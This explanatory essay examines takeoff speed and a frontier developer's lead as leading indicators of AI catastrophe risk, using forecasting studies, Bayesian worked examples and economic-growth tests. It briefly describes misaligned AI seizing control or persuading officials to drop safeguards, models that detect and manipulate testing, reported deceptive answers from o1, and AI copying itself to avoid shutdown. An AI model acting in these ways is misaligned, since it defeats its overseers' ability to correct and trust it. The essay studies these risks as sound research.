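# Leading indicators of AI catastrophe risk: takeoff speed and the frontier developer's lead

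## What takeoff speed and a developer's lead are, and why they bear on catastrophe risk

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from about human-level ability to far beyond it. A developer's lead is how far the most advanced AI company is ahead of the next. Researchers who study the risk of AI-caused disasters pay attention to both because each could plausibly raise or lower that risk. Signs of both may also appear before the most powerful systems exist. That would make them leading indicators, meaning quantities that people can observe now and that change the probability of a later event.

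Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete with one another and use their own models heavily to build the next ones. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from 80,000 Hours, mentions coding, testing and setting up experiments as typical uses.

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes, so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the forecaster states the scale. Some forecasters mean human extinction, while others mean the death of more than 10% of humanity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing the worst risks, applies the term "catastrophic risk" to existential threats and to "fundamental destabilization of global systems", without specifying a death toll.

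### AI that improves AI

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the idea behind a fast takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also guessed that the step up from human level might be small, because whoever could build a machine of ordinary intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

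Good's argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but it does not settle the loop's pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he treated the rate of growth in a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom expected optimization power to grow during takeoff and thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. The summary finds the argument unconvincing.

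In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, a researcher who has worked on takeoff for several years, gave a toy example that shows the source of the disagreement. One AI doing research takes three months to write three papers, and the findings double the AI's running efficiency, so the same chips can now run two copies. Further improvements are harder to find. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates anyway. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before.

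Davidson cited evidence from image-recognition algorithms that very slightly favored acceleration, but he warned that the data were noisy and might not apply to more general systems. He thought the strongest objection was that much AI research consists of large experiments, which extra thinking can't speed up. Economists he had spoken to expected bottlenecks of this kind, and an extreme version of their view would limit the speed-up to two or three times. 80,000 Hours reports that experts put a 40–60% chance on the intelligence explosion argument being broadly correct, but only a 10% chance on AI becoming vastly more capable than humans within two years of matching them.

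### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Measuring takeoff speed requires choosing a quantity to track, a starting point and an end point. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the rise in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the rise in its effects on the economy and society. For capabilities, Davidson mostly used the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could make the necessary adjustments profitably and within a year.

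Either the capabilities takeoff or the impact takeoff can be the faster of the two. Regulation and caution might keep very able systems out of the economy for decades, so that capabilities take off quickly but impact takes off slowly. Or the same barriers might hold until a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, seizes control by force, and nearly all of the impact arrives at once. Physical limits could also restrain the impact. In Davidson's growth model, raising the supply of thinking without limit while holding buildings, machines and technology fixed increases total output only about fourfold. Davidson considered impact takeoff probably more important than capabilities takeoff and harder to forecast.

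Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* objects to the label "slow takeoff" because capability can climb alarmingly quickly without any sudden jump. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from handling 20% of tasks to handling 100%, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. 80,000 Hours describes a "faster" camp that expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and a "slower" camp that expects an acceleration over 5 to 20 years, which is still quick by the standards of most institutions.

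### A lead in months, in capability and in computing power

A developer's lead can be measured in time, capability or computing power. The lead in calendar time is how long the second developer needs to reach the point where the first is today. The lead in capability is the gap between their best systems on a single date. The lead in computing power is the difference between the stocks of chips they use to train and run their models.

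The conversion rate between these units depends on how fast AI software improves. The research group Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training algorithms had improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a figure Davidson used in his talk. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has training algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient. Davidson also considered software progress ten times faster, which he thought a real possibility once AI can do all the cognitive work of AI researchers. A six-month lead would then mean a 100-fold advantage in efficiency. A lead that hardly matters at the ordinary pace of progress could therefore matter a great deal during a takeoff.

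How well outsiders can judge a lead also depends on the unit used to measure it. Davidson pointed out that Anthropic could form a rough idea of how much computing power OpenAI expected to get, and when, but it had no comparable view of OpenAI's software progress. If software comes to drive most of the improvement, computing power will become a poorer guide to the overall lead.

### Why a fast takeoff might be more dangerous

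The main argument is that a faster takeoff would leave less time to act. According to Davidson's report, people would have less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. Researchers would have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm, and work on controlling AI may be most useful in that period. Fewer people would also be paying attention. In his talk, Davidson added that the period when AI could most accelerate its own development is also when extreme capabilities would appear and when humans might lose the ability to understand and oversee their systems.

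To illustrate the strain, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on a response. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. The strain arises because human thought and institutional calendars do not speed up with technology. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also describe a century at its normal pace in which everyone is awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

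A fast takeoff may, however, allow more years to prepare beforehand. Davidson notes that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a fast takeoff tends to start later, because earlier systems did less to speed up development. But people would have to prepare without the most informative systems to study.

### Why a lead could help or harm

Suppose a developer has a system that is ready except for six months of safety work. With a year's lead, it can do the work and still release first, but with a one-month lead it has to choose between the two. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) formally model this pressure in *Racing to the precipice*, where each team gains from finishing first and can do so by skimping on precautions.

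Anthropic, for example, previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It changed the policy in February 2026. The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

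The episode shows a frontier developer making its caution depend on the lead it believes it has. The company's explanation doesn't prove that competition forced the change, since a company with products to sell has other reasons to prefer a looser rule. The episode also doesn't show that a comfortable lead would produce caution. But it does make the invisibility of software progress itself a hazard, because a developer that can't tell whether it is ahead may behave as though it were behind.

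A large lead brings a different danger. In the extreme case, one actor gains enough power to dominate all others, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the chapter where he develops the idea, links this advantage to takeoff speed. Leading projects in the past have tended to be a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. If takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. A smaller head start would therefore be enough in a faster takeoff. The dominant actor could also be human. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a risk separate from takeover by AI.

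Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an invention does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and generally earns more by selling or leasing the invention than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was possible but unlikely.

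Davidson's faster scenario happens to give the same number, since four orders of magnitude in a year is a factor of 10,000. The two figures are only partly comparable, because Davidson's refers to the efficiency of training algorithms, and a company's factories, laboratories and security forces would not improve along with it. The crux in both cases is whether progress can accelerate sharply while rivals are still months behind. Christiano himself agreed that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world.

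### How a slow takeoff could end badly

A slow takeoff could also end in catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any sudden jump in capability and without any AI system plotting to take over. The paper argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. If AI does the work more cheaply, households will no longer receive that money as wages. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give its citizens representation, and firms and states that keep humans in charge would fall behind those that do not.

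Kulveit and colleagues add that output could grow rapidly throughout, so the usual statistics would look healthy. This weakens the claim that a slow takeoff gives people time to notice failures, because more time helps little if nothing looks like a failure. However, their argument depends on AI continuing to advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A slow takeoff offers more opportunities for an interruption, deliberate or not, than a fast one.

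Slow progress also gives more actors time to acquire the leader's capabilities. That reduces the danger of one actor dominating the rest, but it can also spread some capabilities that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Anthropic sets one of its thresholds at AI that could significantly help people with undergraduate-level technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and it relies on filters and access controls to prevent such use. These safeguards do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it elsewhere.

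### What makes a good leading indicator

An indicator has to be observable, and it has to appear early enough for someone to act on it. Economic growth may come too late. Davidson calls economic measures lagging indicators of capability and warns that the signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. The share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate is more relevant, but Davidson concedes that nobody can measure it straightforwardly.

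An indicator must also help observers tell the hypotheses apart. Test scores would probably rise steadily before either a fast or a slow takeoff, so a steady rise is weak evidence about speed, however precise the measurement. An indicator should also be hard to game, because developers have commercial and political reasons to prefer some readings to others. The models may become a problem too, since Anthropic acknowledges that its technology may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

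Davidson's talk proposed two warning signs that show how hard it is to meet all of these demands together. One is three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in under 18 months. The other is AI that can perform a wide range of difficult AI research tasks on its own. The first would detect a gradual acceleration, and the second is meant to catch a sudden one caused by a single new model. Both bear directly on takeoff speed and could be observed before the wider economy responds. But the AI companies hold the best data on both, and they have the most reason to slant it.

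### An illustrative update

Bayes' theorem links an indicator to a forecast. In the same 1965 work, Good wrote that every practical inference should combine prior probabilities with the "weights of evidence". The numbers below are invented to show the method.

Let the probability of a fast takeoff be 30%, and let catastrophe have a probability of 20% if takeoff is fast and 5% if it is slow. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

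0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

Now an observation comes in that is three times likelier if a fast takeoff is on the way. The odds of a fast takeoff were 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by three gives about 1.29, which corresponds to a probability of about 56%. The probability of catastrophe becomes

0.5625 × 0.20 + 0.4375 × 0.05 ≈ 0.134, or about 13.4%.

Had the observation been equally likely under both hypotheses, the multiplier would have been one, and both probabilities would have stayed where they were.

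The absence of a signal can also be informative. Suppose the signal had a 60% chance of appearing before a fast takeoff and a 20% chance before a slow one, which is the same ratio of three. Its absence is then half as likely before a fast takeoff (40%) as before a slow one (80%), so not seeing it lowers the forecast probability of a fast takeoff.

| What the observer sees | Likelihood under fast ÷ likelihood under slow | Probability of fast takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
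|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 30% | 9.5% |
| Signal appears | 3 | 56% | 13.4% |
| Signal fails to appear | 0.5 | 18% | 7.6% |
| Evidence equally likely either way | 1 | 30% | 9.5% |

Before the answer is known, the forecasts it could lead to average out to the original 9.5%. The question is more useful the further apart those forecasts are, which is roughly what forecasters mean by its value of information. Even certainty of a fast takeoff could raise this forecast only to 20%, and someone who thought both kinds of takeoff equally dangerous would learn nothing about catastrophe from any indicator of speed. The calculation also assumes that the evidence bears on catastrophe only through takeoff speed. A burst of AI progress that also exposed failures of control would require a further adjustment.

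The same arithmetic applies to the lead, but the conditional probabilities are harder to estimate because it is unclear whether a wide lead makes catastrophe more or less likely. On learning that the lead is wide, a forecaster who expects the leader to use it to work on safety will lower their estimate of the risk, while one who mainly fears concentrated power will raise it.

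## Which indicators move forecasts of extinction: the conditional trees experiment

Updating a forecast with Bayes' theorem requires likelihoods, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect some. From May 2022 to October 2023, it looked for near-term events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The resulting paper, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), defines such an extinction as the human population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

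### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on short-term questions. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change it. The interviewer asked for the new probability if that event happened, then repeated the exercise for a later date. The answers form a conditional tree, a branching series of possible events with a forecast of extinction for each branch.

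Staff turned the interview answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the risk, spent about a minute on each. A short list went into a longer survey, with about 20 minutes per question. Two more questions were added later, bringing the total from the interviews to 13. The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts rated smaller random selections, so each question they covered received only four to six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

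### Value of information

An alarming event makes a poor indicator if it almost certainly won't happen, and so does a likely event that would change nobody's mind. Value of information combines the two considerations. Let U be extinction and c the indicator event. Then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where P(U|c) is the probability of extinction if the event happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q lies from an old one p:

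D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so raw scores are hard to compare between people. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each score by its maximum, the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. That maximum is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), where p is the person's current forecast.

One superforecaster's answers show the formula at work. The question asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, or certain housing or jobs. This person put extinction at 0.1%, gave the event a 0.5% chance, and would raise the extinction forecast to 10% if it happened. Because the two possible forecasts must average back to 0.1%, the forecast if nothing happens is

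(0.001 − 0.005 × 0.10) ÷ 0.995 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The value of information is then

0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.00198.

The maximum score for a forecast of 0.1% is about 0.00791, and the question scores 25% of that. More than 90% of the question's score comes from an event that the forecaster gave a 1 in 200 chance.

### The questions that ranked highest

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table gives the highest-ranked questions and a few others that relate to takeoff speed or the frontier developer's lead. The "risk multiplier" is the average factor by which superforecasters would multiply their extinction forecast if the event happened.

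| Event | Due | Chance, per superforecasters | Risk multiplier | Share of maximum value: superforecasters | Share of maximum value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 23 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, votes, travel or other basics | 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
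| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading developer's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| High AI spending, hard alignment, little political attention | 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned human-level AI exists | 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
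| AI arms race with no dominant actor | 2030 | 39% | 1.0 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| A machine matches humans on a broad test | 2040 | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

None of the top questions directly measures takeoff speed or a developer's lead. The deep-learning question comes closest to measuring speed, since it tracks how quickly AI spreads through the economy. But doubling every two years is steady growth of about 41% a year, which is weak evidence about takeoff speed. The score is also fragile, because every superforecaster who answered in the one-minute round two months earlier gave the question a value of zero.

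The arms-race question comes closest to measuring the frontier developer's lead, but neither group expected it to be very informative. This may be partly because of its wording. One way for it to resolve "yes" requires heavy private investment in AI and a second-largest technology company worth at least 70% as much as the largest. The other depends on how the US and China compare in the size of their economies and in government spending on AI. Neither depends on whether the leading developer is two weeks or two years ahead of its rivals.

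Several of the 75 questions addressed fast takeoff. One was whether world output would double within two years while wellbeing fell, and another was whether output would grow by more than 70% in three years. Neither reached the longer survey, but this is weak evidence that they are poor indicators, because the first round poorly predicted the experts' later ratings. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the first round, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

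Turning a good idea into a question could also remove what made it useful. One expert proposed AI systems helping to develop AI systems as an indicator, which is close to the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. The finished question was instead about review articles and apps produced solely by AI, and about how much mechanical engineers depend on AI.

### People who disagree, looking for a test

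In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a related project, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposed views worked together to find out why they disagreed. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all domain experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Most of these questions would be resolved by 2030. Existential catastrophe here includes a collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so the forecasts aren't interchangeable with those in the conditional trees study.

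The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their minds. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things such as copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the median pair's disagreement, or 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

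The figure is small partly because a forecaster's possible updated forecasts, weighted by probability, must average out to the current one. The two sides could therefore expect to converge much only if they disagreed about the likely answer to a question but agreed on what it would mean. The institute similarly argues that if one question could settle so much, the groups would probably disagree less already.

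Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not look like strong cruxes, but the groups disagreed about something close to takeoff speed. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Most sceptics therefore expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and a world that AI controls. The institute lists this disagreement among its unanswered questions, and nothing expected by 2030 seemed able to resolve it.

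### Why the two groups would update on different evidence

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. A demonstration of dangerous behaviour would therefore surprise them. Their best cruxes concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully sought power. The concerned group already expected such behaviour, so several years without a demonstration would surprise them. They reasoned from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They most wanted to know whether anyone could make advanced AI safe, and their best cruxes concerned alignment.

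The same condition can move the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. In the conditional trees study, experts raised their forecasts of extinction by half on average if there was no aligned human-level AI by 2070, while superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition to mean that nobody had built human-level AI. The experts presumably pictured a world where it had been built but not aligned.

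Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary argued over whether the concerned group's reliance on theory counts against it. One suggested that the group has to rely on theory, since anyone who predicts a break with history has no precedent to cite. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. Both points seem right to me, but neither addresses a weakness on the sceptics' side, which is that a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away.

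### How far to trust the rankings

The panel was so small that a single answer could decide a ranking. The superforecaster in the worked example accounted for most of the 3.55% average for the question about AI shutting people out of basic services. The other seven averaged about 0.5%, which would put the question below several others due by 2030. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the ninefold advantage over popular questions would shrink to about sixfold without that one answer. In the longer survey, no difference between individual questions was statistically significant in either group after correction for multiple comparisons.

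The ninefold figure also compares questions that were selected in different ways. Most of the interview questions in the longer survey had already done well in a first round, which included some of the same superforecasters. The comparison questions were chosen for their popularity, and nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. The result is decent evidence that a deliberate search finds better indicators than popularity does, but weaker evidence about the typical question that comes out of an interview.

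Individual forecasters were not always consistent, either. For questions due by 2030, the superforecasters' one-minute scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with their later scores. Scores were much more consistent for questions with later due dates, though a few very large values account for much of that. Two superforecasters also raised their overall extinction forecasts about fourfold between July 2023 and the spring of 2024. Only two events in the survey had a larger average multiplier.

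Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for decades. Superforecasters built their records mostly on questions that closed within a year or two, and there is little evidence on whether people make good conditional forecasts. Many participants at first gave mathematically impossible answers, rating extinction together with the indicator event as more likely than extinction overall. Value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, but they may be wrong about that or change their minds for bad reasons.

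A high score also does not show that an event causes extinction, because McCaslin and colleagues did not ask interviewees to name only causes. For example, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot, an alarming but survivable incident, as without one. Such an incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting, and Will Aldred questioned the result for this reason in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The institute replied that the sample was very small and that this kind of incident might not provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group said that escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their forecast, mostly for the same reason Aldred gave. A government that suppressed warning shots to improve the indicator could therefore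 make catastrophe more likely.

### Indicators that have come due

Most of the questions remain open. No AI incident has killed a million people, and the deep-learning question cannot resolve positively before 2030 because revenue has to keep doubling until then. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction alongside four of the indicators, with dates of 2030 and 2050.

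The answer to the question about deceptive AI is probably already "yes". The question can resolve "yes" in three ways, one of which requires only that a leading developer publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its state-of-the-art systems. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model sometimes gave deceptive answers, which appears to meet that condition. But the study's short description of the question refers to a costly incident, and this condition can be met without any incident. Superforecasters who had said they would triple their extinction forecast after a "yes" could therefore reasonably decline to do so.

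The question about AI shutting people out of basic services could resolve for equally undramatic reasons. For example, it would resolve if AI systems kept 1% of a country's population from accessing a meaningful part of their money for a year. McCaslin and colleagues note that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime. Automated fraud checks with long delays might be enough, and few people would see them as a sign of extinction.

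### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

The institute now surveys a much larger panel (LEAP), whose 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked for separate forecasts, under slow and rapid AI progress, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

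| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written comments that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

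All three groups also estimated the probability of a much smaller disaster by 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters in the earlier studies were far less worried than experts about extinction, but their scepticism evidently does not extend to serious accidents.

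Experts and superforecasters in the survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

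The catastrophe forecasts suggest that the pace of AI progress is a better indicator than the conditional trees rankings imply. If a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance, treats slow progress as the only alternative, and adopts the median expert's figures for 2100, the overall probability of catastrophe is 4.4%. Learning which scenario is coming would then provide about 8% of the maximum value of information. In the conditional trees study, no question due by 2030 averaged more than 3.6%. The comparison favors the LEAP question because it leaves out every scenario between the two extremes, and because catastrophe is a less extreme outcome than extinction. The scenarios also specify how capable AI will be in 2030, but not the takeoff speed. A forecaster could expect human-level AI by 2030 followed by a slow takeoff, or human-level AI later followed by a very fast one.

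## Takeoff speed as a forecasting question: economic growth and months to superintelligence

A forecast of takeoff speed needs a start and an end that other people can check. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval, and he called that outcome a slow takeoff. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

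The test measures impact takeoff, whereas Davidson later defined takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. Christiano thought economic output was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages.

### Two doublings

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and one that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth to average about six times today's rate for four years.

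The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost every takeoff would count as slow, because the four years that end with a one-year doubling would normally contain a doubling too.

Suppose annual growth rises from 3% to 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Over the four years before the last one, output grows by a factor of

1.06 × 1.12 × 1.25 × 1.50 ≈ 2.23,

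so this is a slow takeoff. If growth instead stays at 3% for three years, spends one year at 30% and then reaches 100%, the factor is only 1.03³ × 1.30 ≈ 1.42, and the takeoff is fast. An economy could thus go from ordinary growth to doubling every year within five years and still count as a slow takeoff.

The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such times only between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. This favors a slow takeoff as the default, although output estimates for prehistory are very uncertain.

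### What each answer was meant to show

Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the period before anyone builds powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems will transform the world first, and people will have to make decisions about AGI while "everything is already going crazy". If takeoff is fast, the world just before AGI will look much as it did in 2018, except that someone will be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

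He argued that takeoff would be slow because a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception. He thought the best argument against his view was that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees despite being closely related. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will deliberately make their early systems useful.

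Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated this reasoning in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, added only a little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. Usefulness can also depend on thresholds outside the technology. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval still takes months.

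Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. If he is right, Christiano's test would give no warning.

### Growth as a lagging indicator

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised a broader objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020). He argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen well before any visible disaster. Advances in AI would cause both economic acceleration and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Growth could therefore be a lagging indicator of the danger.

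An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but it would be too expensive to replace most workers. Building factories might take longer than seizing power. Rival states might also keep their best AI to themselves, so it would contribute little to the world economy. A misaligned system might not need to seize power at first if it could persuade officials to ignore people demanding more safeguards.

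Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth had already accelerated by 1700. Britain's population, for instance, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

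In a later comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo summarised Christiano's response, which was that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy one generation widely enough to accelerate the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. He also objected to the historical precedent.

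This reply depends on deployment keeping up with research, which is plausible for software that companies can install quickly but less so for robots and factories. The reply is weakest if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, because each generation would have less time to affect the economy before its successor appeared.

Even when growth does come first, it may be a late signal. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. World growth in the fourth year is still below 10%, although the AI part has grown to 16 times its original size. The first four-year doubling of the whole economy is not complete until the seventh year, when the AI part is about half of the economy. This takeoff would correctly count as slow under Christiano's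 test, but people who waited for the result would have missed most of the time available to prepare.

Kokotajlo preferred to define a slower takeoff by five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- smaller failures that people can learn from
- a diversity of AI systems
- widespread alarm about the risk
- progress spread across many projects
- a world already changing in strange and important ways.

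These conditions are closer to what matters for catastrophe, but he admitted they lack precise resolution criteria. He thought the share prices of AI companies were a much better measure than world output, though not a great one.

### Months from weak AGI to superintelligence

Another way to forecast takeoff speed is to estimate how long AI will take to get from one level of ability to a higher one, regardless of economic growth. On December 30, 2021, the user casens opened a Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), on the number of months between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI.

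The period starts with a "weakly general" AI. A separate Metaculus question defines this as a single system that can solve language puzzles called Winograd schemas, do well on the SAT university entrance exam, play a classic Atari game and pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. The period ends when an AI can match or beat the best humans in each field at any task humans could perform in 2021. It may do so by designing other systems, including robots that play professional football. Metaculus will rely on a broad consensus among the media and historians to decide when this has happened.

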